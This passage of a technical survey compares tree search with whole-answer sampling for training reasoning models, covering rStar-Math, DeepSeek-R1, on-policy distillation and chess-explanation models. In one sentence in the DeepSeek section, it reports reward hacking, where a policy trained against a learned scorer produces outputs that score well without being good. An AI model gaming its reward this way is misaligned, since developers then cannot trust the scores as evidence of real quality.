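where r is the network's score for a step, between −1 and 1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss is 0.69 when the network scores both steps equally and falls to 0.13 when it puts them as far apart as it can. It depends only on which step was better, so noise in the size of the difference does no harm.

From the third round on, the preference model gives each new step a starting score, so the search can separate promising steps from poor ones without first running simulations. For each problem, the program trains the policy on the two correct solutions with the highest average step scores. Like STaR and ReST-EM, rStar-Math retrains the original model each round. The training set had 747,000 problems with known answers, some of which GPT-4 had written.

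### Four rounds

The first row of the table shows the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, had 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. A "direct" score comes from one answer without search. A score with search comes from the trajectory that the preference model ranks highest, out of 8 on MATH and 16 on AIME.

| Round | Olympiad-level training problems solved | MATH, direct | AIME, direct | MATH, with search | AIME, with search |
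|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 58.8% | 0.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 21.0% | 69.6% | 3.3% | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 73.6% | 10.0% | 86.6% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 75.8% | 16.7% | 87.0% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 80.6% | 78.4% | 26.7% | 89.4% | 50.0% |

With 64 trajectories, the final scores were 90.0% and 53.3%. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first commercial reasoning models, scored 85.5% and 44.6%.

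The direct scores rose steadily, while the scores with search jumped in the second round. Most of that jump came from the preference model. When Guan and colleagues kept the first-round policy and replaced only the preference model, the MATH score rose from 75.2% to 84.1% with the second-round version and to 87.0% with the fourth. They had trained a scorer that improved from round to round, which DeepSeek had not managed to do.

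The share of training problems solved is harder to interpret, because the amount of search grew along with the models. The first round used 8 simulations per problem. The second used 16, plus another 16 if none succeeded. In the fourth, problems still unsolved got 64 more simulations and then up to 128, with 16 proposals at each step and a second tree built from a different random seed. By the end, the search had solved 90% of the training problems. Guan and colleagues checked 20 of the unsolved problems by hand and found that 19 had a wrong recorded answer, so there was little left to gain from searching longer.

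### A larger model's head start

The first round of *rStar-Math* used distillation, although the abstract describes the method as working "without distillation from superior models". The model was trained on solutions from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which has 236 billion parameters, over 30 times as many as the model being trained. This round supplied 10.8 of the 19.6 points that the policy gained on MATH without search. It also took most of the computation, occupying 80 H100 processors for about two weeks. Generating the data for the other three rounds took 60 slower A100s about 13 days in total.

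The later rounds used no solutions from a larger model, and they produced most of the improvement on hard problems. The direct AIME score rose from 3.3% after the first round to 26.7% after the fourth, twice the larger model's 13.3%. The final policy beat the larger model on five of seven tests and lost on the other two, GSM8K and a set of competition problems from 2023. A fairer description would be one round of distillation followed by three of self-improvement.

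The experiment doesn't show whether the small model could have started on its own. The base model solved 58.8% of the MATH problems in one try, so it would have produced plenty of correct solutions to train on. It would probably have needed more rounds, especially for Olympiad problems, where it would have found very few solutions at first.

### Search compared with plain sampling

For expert iteration, it matters more whether tree search makes better training data than sampling whole solutions does. Guan and colleagues tested this by training the base model on several datasets. The first three datasets in this table came from their own small models, with two correct solutions per problem.

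| Training solutions | MATH | AIME | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 78.4% | 26.7% | 47.1% |
| Best of 32 samples, chosen by an outcome reward model | 73.4% | 13.3% | 44.7% |
| Random samples | 72.4% | 10.0% | 41.0% |
| NuminaMath, an open collection written with GPT-4 | 69.6% | 10.0% | 37.2% |

The model trained on the search data is clearly the best, but the search used far more computation. The sampling method generated 32 solutions per problem. The search ran at least 16 simulations, with up to 16 proposals at each step, and over a hundred simulations on the hardest problems. Some of the search's advantage must come from solving hard problems that 32 samples missed, and several hundred samples might have solved many of those too.

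The test-time comparisons have the same weakness. Guan and colleagues give their search and best-of-n the same number of finished solutions, but one search trajectory on an AIME problem takes 15,693 generated tokens on average. GPT-4o's ordinary solutions to competition problems average 711 tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. At that length, best-of-n could write about 22 solutions with the tokens used for one search trajectory.

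rStar-Math also compares three ways of using a reward model. Best-of-n with an outcome reward model scored 82.6% on MATH. Tree search guided by a network that predicts step scores directly reached 88.2%. Replacing that network with the preference model, which learns from pairs, raised the score to 89.4% and solved one more AIME problem. Most of the gain therefore came from scoring individual steps and spending more computation on the search, but the experiment doesn't separate those two effects.

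### Why DeepSeek dropped tree search

DeepSeek tried a broadly similar loop. The team prompted a model to tag its reasoning steps so that each could be a node in the search tree. They then used Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a value model trained beforehand, to search for answers to a collection of questions. They trained both the policy and the value model on the results and repeated the process. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no scores for these experiments but describes two difficulties.

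One obstacle was the number of possible continuations of a text, which grows exponentially with length. To keep the tree manageable, the team limited how many branches could grow from each node, but the search then sometimes got stuck in local optima, which are solutions better than any others in the explored part of the tree but worse than some outside it.

A tree search with a strict limit on branches can explore less than plain sampling does. Suppose a problem needs an unusual first step that the model proposes 5% of the time. If the search opens only four branches at the start, there is an 81% chance that none of them contains the step, and searching further below those branches won't find it. Sixty-four independent whole solutions would include the step with a probability of 96%. AlphaProof gets around the limit by drawing more tactics at states it keeps returning to. In its last round,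 rStar-Math used 16 proposals in each of two separate trees, which would cut the chance of missing the step to 19%.

The other difficulty was the value model. It guides every step of the search, so its mistakes affect everything the search produces, and the team found it hard to train one that could judge partial solutions finely enough to keep improving. In other tests, on GSM8K and MATH, value networks trained alongside a language model also barely beat random guessing at comparing alternative next steps. Sampling several continuations from a step and counting the successes is more accurate. rStar-Math's simulations do essentially this, but they take so much computation that people train networks to replace them.

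DeepSeek-R1 reports similar trouble with process reward models. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether it is correct. A policy trained against a learned scorer also tends to produce outputs that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

These failures are weak evidence against tree search in general, as the team itself cautions. They happened early in the project, and the team gives no details of the model or the search budget. Reinforcement learning had also failed early on with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, and worked only on larger ones, so tree search may have failed because the models were too small. The team found that tree search could improve answers at test time with a value model trained in advance, but they couldn't get steady improvement from repeated rounds of search and training. rStar-Math had an easier task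 because it dealt only with mathematics problems that have a single final answer and could use Python for the calculations.

The search rule may also have been part of the problem. On GSM8K and on Game24, an arithmetic puzzle, AlphaZero-style search can lower a language model's accuracy as the search budget grows. The decline disappeared when AlphaZero's noise and selection rule were replaced with a rule that samples a set of candidates and repeatedly drops the weaker half, with no change to the model.

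### Whole answers instead

DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method. It trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. The model wrote 16 complete answers to each question, and a program rewarded correct final answers, code that passed its tests, and use of the required format. This needed no value model, learned scorer or division of answers into steps. Over 10,400 training steps with 32 questions each, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers.

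Its single-try score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote among 16 answers reached 86.7%. This model, R1-Zero, was hard to read, however, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within an answer. The team made the final R1 in four stages, again starting from the base model:

1. They fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. They trained it with reinforcement learning, adding a reward for staying in one language.
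3. They sampled several answers to each of a large set of questions from the resulting model and kept only the correct and readable ones. This gave about 600,000 examples, to which they added about 200,000 on writing, translation and other general tasks, and used all 800,000 for supervised training.
4. They ran reinforcement learning again, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correct reasoning.

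The third stage is a round of expert iteration that searches by sampling whole answers. The filter was less strict than in the earlier stages. For some questions that no fixed rule could check, DeepSeek-V3 compared the model's answer with a reference answer. The table gives single-try scores for AIME and for LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and win rates for AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

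| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 50.0% | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 57.5% | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 64.6% | 62.1% |
| After stage 4 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 87.6% |

Training on the accepted answers added 4.1 points on AIME, far less than the 15 points from the reinforcement learning before it. But creating the data took only about 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours used for R1-Zero and R1 together, and the 800,000 examples can be reused to train any model.

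The team fine-tuned six smaller open models on them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

| Smaller model | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% |

For comparison, DeepSeek-R1 also reports training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the model of the same size that had learned from R1's answers. For a small model, copying a strong one evidently worked better than reinforcement learning, though it depended on somebody having already paid to train the strong model.

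DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model can be compared fairly directly with rStar-Math because both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. rStar-Math's final policy scored 26.7% on AIME with a direct answer and 53.3% with 64 search trajectories, which total about a million generated tokens per problem. DeepSeek's model, trained on R1's answers, scored 55.5% with one answer. Its mathematics training examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, so even a very long answer would use a small fraction of rStar-Math's million.

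DeepSeek's approach used far less compute at test time but more in training. Generating rStar-Math's data took roughly 27,000 H100-hours and 19,000 A100-hours, about a third of the GPU-hours DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek's student also had a teacher almost a hundred times its size. Nobody knows how well rStar-Math's loop would have done with DeepSeek's teacher and compute, or how well whole-answer reinforcement learning would have done with rStar-Math's.

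### Putting search back into training

A fair test would train two copies of the same model on the same problems with the same total computation, including search, scoring and training. One copy would learn from tree search and the other from whole answers, and both would take the final test without search. Several teams have since put tree search back into training, and some come closer to this standard than others.

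*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *The Invisible Leash*, describes one such method. It starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that has already had reinforcement learning, and uses tree search only where the model still struggles. The model gets four tries at each problem, and the search typically runs only if its success rate is below 25%, meaning that all four tries failed. The search compares all the unexpanded nodes in the tree and continues from the best one, rather than walking down from the root every time. The comparison takes into account the value of the node's parent, the model's uncertainty and the depth. If the search finds no correct answer, the model trains against the wrong solution in which it was most confident. If it finds one and the problem remains hard, the program stores the solution and mixes it with fresh attempts in later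 rounds, so it doesn't have to repeat the search.

The trained model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics tests, the best result for its size at the time, and training took 5.7 times fewer GPU-hours than continuing ordinary reinforcement learning. Because search used less computation, the unequal budgets strengthen the case for it. But continued training was a weak baseline. Wu and colleagues chose their starting point because ordinary training levels off after thousands of steps, so continuing it was bound to look inefficient. Concentrating on unsolved problems and storing their solutions might have helped even without tree search.

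TreeRL, another 2025 method, branches from the places in a solution where the model is most uncertain, instead of at random. It uses the results of the branches to judge the steps before them, so it needs no separate process reward model. TreeRL reports that this search is more efficient for the same number of generated tokens, and that training on it beats ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Comparing methods at equal tokens is better than comparing them at equal numbers of solutions, because branches share their opening text and so take fewer tokens to generate than the same number of complete solutions.

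Branching can help even when it finds no new solutions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each chain of reasoning leads to one answer, and whether that answer is right depends partly on luck. If a chain leads to the correct answer 80% of the time, training will treat it as a failure one time in five. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2026) proves that sampling more chains never removes this noise completely, whereas sampling M answers from the same chain reduces the variance of the estimate to V(1 − V)/M, where V is the chain's true success rate. For the 80% chain, the typical error is 0.4 with one answer and 0.1 with sixteen.

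In March 2026, the programmer Ayush Tambde tried a small version of AlphaZero's recipe, described in *Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO* (2026). These details come from a Korean summary of the post, *PPO를 활용한 언어 모델의 Tree Search Distillation*. Tree search made little difference on GSM8K, so Tambde switched to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Each node was a reasoning step, and several searches shared one tree, guided by a small value network added to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. He then used PPO to train the model on the solutions. Rewarding only correct answers made training unstable, so he based the reward on how close the result came to the target. For example, a result of 90 for a target of 100 earned 0.8.

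| Training method | Countdown score without search |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| Best-of-n | 7.7% |
| CISPO, a method related to GRPO | 8.4% |
| Tree search | 11.3% |

The gain is large in relative terms, but Tambde confirmed in reply to a question about the post that tree search used more computation than GRPO to produce each training example. Another reader asked whether the search itself beat best-of-n with the same amount of computation, and got no answer. Tambde moved to the Countdown puzzle because it rewards trying many combinations, so the lack of a difference on GSM8K is arguably the more relevant result for ordinary reasoning.

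Tambde also suggested that DeepSeek's attempt suffered from using UCT, which ignores the policy's probabilities, instead of AlphaGo Zero's rule, which uses them. This is possible, but DeepSeek didn't name the rule in its account of the experiment, and rStar-Math improved for four rounds with UCT.

The most careful comparison is *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, September 2026). It takes complete solutions that the model has already written and uses a value model to estimate where a fresh continuation would improve them most. The model then writes every continuation from those points in the usual way, so the search affects only where sampling starts.

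This creates a counting problem that earlier tree methods could leave uncorrected. If three continuations share one opening, treating all the text as ordinary training data counts the later part three times for every time it counts the opening. Lu and colleagues correct this by giving each continuation a third of the weight. In their measurements, adding 15 continuations raised the relative error in the direction of the training update from 0.125 to 0.488 without the correction, but left it at about 0.125 with the correction. Choosing branching points after seeing the results still introduces some bias, and they derive an upper limit on it.

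They trained four Qwen3 models with this method and with ordinary PPO, using the same number of rollouts for each, and tested all the models without search. Tree search raised the average single-try score by 0.72 to 2.32 percentage points, depending on the model, and pass@32 by 0.44 to 2.33 points. Equal numbers of rollouts may not use exactly equal numbers of tokens or GPU-hours, but this is close to the fair test described above. The method also won on 34 of 57 Atari games, lost on 22 and tied on one, so its advantage varies outside language too.

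On present evidence, tree search is worth trying for ordinary mathematics when whole-answer training has stalled or when most samples fail. Little evidence suggests that it beats whole-answer sampling by a wide margin on the same budget. None of these experiments used a model close to R1's size, and tree search could be more or less useful at that scale.

### Search inside one chain of thought

DeepSeek gave up tree search, but R1 still searches in a sense. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and they increasingly included checks, revisions of earlier steps and alternative approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. A model that writes out an approach, detects a mistake and starts again is exploring several branches one after another in the same text.

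Searching within a single chain of thought has advantages over an outside search. A later attempt can use what went wrong in an earlier one, which independent samples can't do. The model can also stop early on easy problems, and R1 uses fewer tokens on them. But a model can persist with a wrong approach throughout a chain, so separate samples still help. With 64 tries, R1 solved 90.0% of the AIME problems at least once, compared with 79.8% for one try.

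Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, had earlier taught this behaviour directly, again using Countdown. They wrote out every step of conventional search programs' searches as text and trained a language model on it from scratch. For the numbers 4, 6 and 9 and a target of 30, an invented example would go roughly like this: 4 + 6 = 10, leaving 9 and 10; 10 + 9 = 19, not the target; 10 × 9 = 90, not the target; go back to the start; 9 − 4 = 5, leaving 5 and 6; 5 × 6 = 30, target reached. The usual training example would contain only the last two calculations.

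Although these texts are full of dead ends, the model trained on them solved about 25 percentage points more puzzles than one trained only on the shortest correct solutions. Expert iteration usually discards failed attempts, but here they were useful because they included examples of recovering from a wrong turn, which perfect solutions lack. Gandhi and colleagues then improved the model with STaR and with a reinforcement-learning method. The resulting models solved 36% of the previously unsolved puzzles, including some that none of the original search programs could solve.

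An exhaustive search of even a small puzzle can be longer than the model's context, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that stream of search addressed this by using search programs that follow rules of thumb. These programs produce shorter searches but solve fewer puzzles than exhaustive search, so the model starts by imitating a weaker searcher. A tree search outside the model avoids this problem because each branch is a separate text.

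*Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced self-backtracking, which trains a model specifically to notice mistakes. The training data include correct Countdown solutions and partial solutions that end in a mistake, followed by a marker that means "go back". The model learns to write the marker after a mistake without learning to make the mistake. In fast mode, the trained model writes one solution directly. In slow mode, a program samples several continuations, returns to an earlier step wherever the marker appears, and picks the finished solution to which the model assigns the highest probability, so it needs no separate reward model.

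Yang and colleagues used the slow mode as the expert and the fast mode as the apprentice. The slow mode solved training puzzles, and the model trained on its correct solutions so that it could write them directly. Over three rounds, the direct answers came to show the gain that had at first required slow search, as in Hex. Countdown is unusually well suited to this method because a program can produce wrong steps at will and identify exactly where each mistake is. For ordinary mathematics, someone would first have to find the mistakes, which raises the same difficulty DeepSeek had in judging single steps.

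## Turning game search into text a language model can learn from

Mistakes are much easier to find in chess than in ordinary mathematics, because an engine can score any position in a fraction of a second. Researchers have therefore used games to test how much of a search's strength a network keeps when it learns to answer without searching, and whether a language model improves by learning from searches written out as text.

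### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to predict the judgements of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to score each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimated chances of winning, which would take a single machine about 24 years. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, takes a position and a move and predicts the chance of winning after that move. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and picks the move with the highest prediction, without examining the opponent's replies. This is one round of distillation and not a loop, because Stockfish's search never uses the network.

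The network earned a blitz (fast games) rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, a grandmaster-level rating there, but 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because people resign lost positions that a program would play on, ratings in the two groups may not be comparable, and programs exploit the network's tactical mistakes more. The training data scored every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them. To address this, Stockfish chose among the network's top five moves when they all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid calling such networks "grandmaster" because the evidence comes from online blitz and not from slow games.

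A tournament between programs shows better what the network lost. The table includes AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method. Without search, each program picked the move its network scored highest. With search, AlphaZero and Leela ran 400 simulations per move.

| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search |
|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter network, and its teacher Stockfish | 2299 | 2711 |
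| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |

All three gaps are between 410 and 480 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the 270-million-parameter network would score about 9% of the points in a match against its teacher.

These searches were short, and the gap widens with longer ones. The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) was rated 1,658 when it played its most probable move and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. A much smaller network distilled from it reached 2,873 with the same 100,000 searches, so search did not recover all the strength lost in distillation. The best engines are stronger still. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, but these come from a different group of players and can't be compared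 with the 2,895.

Better network design has narrowed the gap somewhat. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on recorded games in which Leela had searched 600 nodes per move. The network treats each square as a token and adjusts its attention to how chess pieces move. On the same scale as before, it reached 2374 from a single run and 2466 when it scored every legal move. Using it to guide Leela's search added over 100 Elo, so a better apprentice improved the expert, as it had in Hex.

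### What a direct answer leaves out

Ruoss and colleagues looked for the cause of the shortfall using a small version of their network. Giving Stockfish ten times as long per move barely changed the share of puzzles the student solved (84.0% and 83.3%), so a stronger teacher would probably not have helped a student of that size. Adding layers stopped helping at about 16. The choice of training target mattered more. With equal numbers of examples, a network trained to predict the scores of moves was about 250 Elo stronger than one trained to predict only the best move. This agrees with the result in Hex, where copying the visit counts worked better than copying the chosen move.

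Some of what remains seems to be due to depth. Miłosz and colleagues tested Leela's version of the Chessformer network on positions with a forced checkmate, having it play its most probable move each time.

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

A longer mate requires more correct moves, but this explains only part of the decline. After the right first move in a mate in five, the position is a mate in four, which the network solves 77.2% of the time. Dividing its 58.0% success rate on mates in five by 77.2% gives an estimate of about 75% for how often it finds the first move. The same calculation gives 83% for a mate in four and 94% for a mate in three. These estimates are rough because each column uses different positions. Still, the network apparently finds the first move less often when the mate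 is further away. A search can follow a forcing line to its end, whereas the network does the same amount of calculation on every position.

Extra training on puzzles doesn't solve the problem. When Miłosz and colleagues tried it, puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but playing strength fell by about 258 Elo.

A language model can also write more before it answers a hard question, as R1 does. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes models trained both to guide an external search and to write out a search in their own text.

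### Search records as written reasoning

*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) turns each search into a short written comparison of moves. The experts are small MuZero-type networks, which search like AlphaZero but use a learned model of the game to predict what happens next. Four of them learned Connect 4, Domineering, a simplified Othello and Tic-Tac-Chess by self-play. The language model takes no part in this self-play, so the experiment tests whether search makes good training data and doesn't show a language model improving itself.

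To generate the data, an expert program plays both sides of a game after up to eight random opening moves, running 50 simulations each turn. It records its preferred move, the visits and values of up to eight moves, and the continuations that follow them. A second program that implements the game's rules then replays the record. It discards the record if the board, legal moves or preferred move don't match, and drops only the affected branch if just an alternative move fails.

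The written version describes the preferred move and sometimes one likely reply by the opponent. It also mentions the most-visited alternative, but only if the preferred move has a value at least 0.05 higher or leads to a better final result. The values help determine what to include but never appear in the text. Suppose a Connect 4 player has three discs stacked in column e, with space above them. The replay drops a disc in e and the game ends, so the text can say that column e wins and column d does not. If neither move had ended the game, the text could describe where the discs landed but couldn't call either move winning.

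Replay therefore guarantees that every move in the text is legal and has the effect described, but the preferred move may not be the best one because it depends on 50 simulations by a small network.

These comparisons make up four-fifths of the 15,600 training examples. The rest are questions about the board, such as which moves are legal. Molfetta and colleagues trained language models on the data in two ways. In the first, the model imitated the written comparisons. In the second, explained below, the model wrote its own answer and a copy that could see the comparison corrected it. As a control, they used the second method with moves from a simple player that follows fixed rules and does no search. Each cell gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, then the win rate in games the model had not trained on.

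| Language model | Before training | Imitation of search text | Correction, rule-based player | Correction, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 / 15% | 30.3 / 20% | 33.9 / 35% | 36.6 / 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 / 45% | 46.8 / 55% | 51.0 / 45% | 51.4 / 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 / 54% | 75.4 / 16% | 74.9 / 56% | 75.0 / 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 / 45% | 20.2 / 45% | 19.3 / 50% | 19.2 / 50% |

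Training on board-game data raised the mathematics score by 12.5 points, but the control, which uses a player that does no searching, accounts for 9.8 of them. Search adds only 2.7 points. Molfetta and colleagues also report that the same training settings scored 31.9 under a different evaluation set-up, a difference larger than those 2.7 points. The win rates for Qwen3-4B-Base are all multiples of 5%, which would fit about 20 games each. If so, the lead of 45% over 35% is two games.

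The large gain also appears in only one of the four rows. Qwen3-4B-Base had not yet learned to follow instructions, and the tests count an answer in the wrong format as incorrect. Some of its improvement probably came from learning to work through a problem and give an answer in the required format, which it could have learned nearly as well from the rule-based player's data. The variety of games may matter more than the strength of the expert. When Molfetta and colleagues used five games and 45 variants of their rules, with the same number of training steps, the mathematics average rose to 39.2.

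### Correcting the student's own attempts

Training models to imitate the search text made them choose legal moves less often in some cases. The rate fell from 65% to 35% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 100% to 31% for Qwen3-8B with thinking on.

A likely reason is that imitation trains a model in situations it won't be in later. During training, the model predicts each word of an expert's text from the expert's preceding words, but when it answers by itself, it has to continue from its own. An early mistake that the expert never makes puts the model in a state it has not trained on, where it is more likely to make another.

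*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced the standard remedy, a method called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner trains on those labels. In one test, the expert was a near-optimal planner for the video game *Super Mario Bros.* Anthony and colleagues used the same idea in Hex, taking positions from the apprentice's games rather than the expert's.

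On-policy distillation applies this to language models. As Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) explains, the student writes an answer and the teacher reads it, giving its own probability for every token the student chose. Each token then gets a penalty of

log p_student(token) − log p_teacher(token)

If the student gives a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 4%, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. If they agree, the penalty is zero. In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalized the phrases that began this approach but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

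This detailed feedback greatly reduces the compute needed for training. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen team in which a model that started at 55.0% on AIME 2024 reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. In its own experiment, 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score of a model that had imitated 400,000 solutions from 60% to 70%. It estimates that reaching 70% by imitation alone would have taken about 2 million solutions. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation needs less compute because the model copies a good strategy instead of having to discover one, as it does in reinforcement learning.

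Molfetta and colleagues had no stronger language model to use as the teacher, so they used a frozen copy of the student and showed it the written search. The copy's advantage over the student comes entirely from that text. The method was sensitive to its settings, and the paper is unclear about which loss function it used. The main text describes one that lowered the mathematics average to 4.0 in results reported in an appendix.

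Correcting the student's own text creates the opposite problem, because the teacher must judge text it would never have written. A chess engine can score any legal position, but a language model's probabilities may be unreliable partway through a muddled argument. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, found this problem in long answers. They improved results by comparing the two models over a set of tokens that are likely under the teacher, instead of only the token the student picked. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher failed to help its student. Success depended on whether the teacher's token scores separated the student's right answers from its wrong ones. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports runs that stopped improving while the student was still far from matching its teacher.

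A mismatch of states does not fully explain the gap in chess either. Miłosz and colleagues point out that Leela's network learned from games played with search but reaches different positions when it plays without search. They trained it further on games it played against itself without search. It gained at most 17 Elo in about 2,000 steps, though that was a short run. A fixed network may be unable to reproduce everything a search does.

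### A chess model that searches with its own explanations

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, come closer to full expert iteration, because their language model supplies the search as well as learning from it. They call its successive versions PAWN-1 to PAWN-8, and the last of these QUEEN. The method adapts value iteration, a classic way of solving games that repeatedly updates the value of each position s:

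V(s) ← max over moves a of [ −V(s after a) ]

A position is worth as much as the best position the player can move to. The minus sign is there because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player. Each repetition carries information back one move, as in exact policy iteration for Hex.

Bhaskar and colleagues replace the number with a written explanation. One round works as follows.

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish considers all three bad, the program swaps the worst for Stockfish's choice.
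2. The model separately explains the position after each of these moves.
3. If one of those explanations recommends a mistake, the program starts again from that position, giving up after five attempts. It is looking for a position that the model may get wrong but whose successors it gets right.
4. A second language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one for the starting position. Its instructions forbid adding anything new.
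5. The program finds the first move where the merged line of play differs from the model's original one, and discards the merged explanation if Stockfish rates its move as worse.
6. The model trains on the explanations that remain, typically about 250,000 of them.

Suppose the model proposes taking a pawn but overlooks that the opponent can then fork its king and rook, attacking both at once. When the model explains the position after the capture, the explanation includes the fork because it is now only one move away. The merged explanation rejects the capture because of the fork, and after training the model may identify the danger from the original position. In the next round, it can account for the fork one move earlier.

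Step 6 is ordinary imitation of finished text. But some of the starting positions come from the current model's own games against Stockfish, including every position in which the player to move made a mistake. The model therefore trains on positions it reaches itself, though the wording isn't its own.

To create a starting model, Bhaskar and colleagues connected a 3-billion-parameter language model to Leela's network, so that it could read Leela's internal representation of the board, and trained the connection on questions about positions and moves. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much larger model, then wrote explanations for 15,000 positions at a cost of about $650. Stockfish filtered out the bad explanations, and training on the remaining 8,602 produced PAWN-1. A variant replaced the explanations written by GPT-5.6-Sol with template sentences built around an engine's analysis.

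| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 (QUEEN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, started with GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations | 1782 | 2024 | 2187 | 2346 | 2539 | 2434 | 2559 | 2697 |
| Elo, started with templates | 2115 | 2432 | 2476 | 2497 | – | – | – | – |

Each rating comes from only 32 games, so the drop at version 6 may be noise, but the 915-point rise is far too large to be noise. QUEEN finished well above GPT-5.6-Sol (2071) and Gemini-3.1-Pro (2201), and close to the median grandmaster's Lichess rating of 2730. The second row shows that the loop can start without a stronger language model. With the templates, it started at a higher level, but its gains had nearly stopped by the fourth version.

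It is harder to say how much of the rise is self-improvement. Stockfish supplies some of the moves, directs the search and filters the results. Leela's network provides most of the chess knowledge, and without it PAWN-1 lost every game. QUEEN also remains weaker than that network playing without search, so the rounds may partly have taught the language model to put Leela's existing chess knowledge into words. Bhaskar and colleagues argue that QUEEN isn't simply copying Leela, because it chose a different move in 53.8% of test positions. But each of these positions had at least five moves of nearly equal value, which is where two good players would be most likely to differ anyway. They tested the effect of removing parts of the system only on PAWN-1, because repeating the later rounds would have taken too much compute, so those tests don't separate the effect of the search from the effect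 of Stockfish's corrections.

QUEEN's explanations improved less than its moves. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts and gave its own explanations 3.61. A judge may favour its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept the weakness and attribute it to the filter, which uses Stockfish to check the moves but doesn't check the explanations. An explanation that recommends a good move because of a pin that isn't on the board can therefore pass the filter and become training data for the next round.

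## Does the loop add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

QUEEN may mostly have learned to express knowledge already in Leela's network, and a similar doubt applies to any loop that starts from a pretrained language model. Training on accepted answers might teach the model to solve new problems, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Most experiments on this question use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so their results may not all apply to expert iteration.

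### The pass@k experiments

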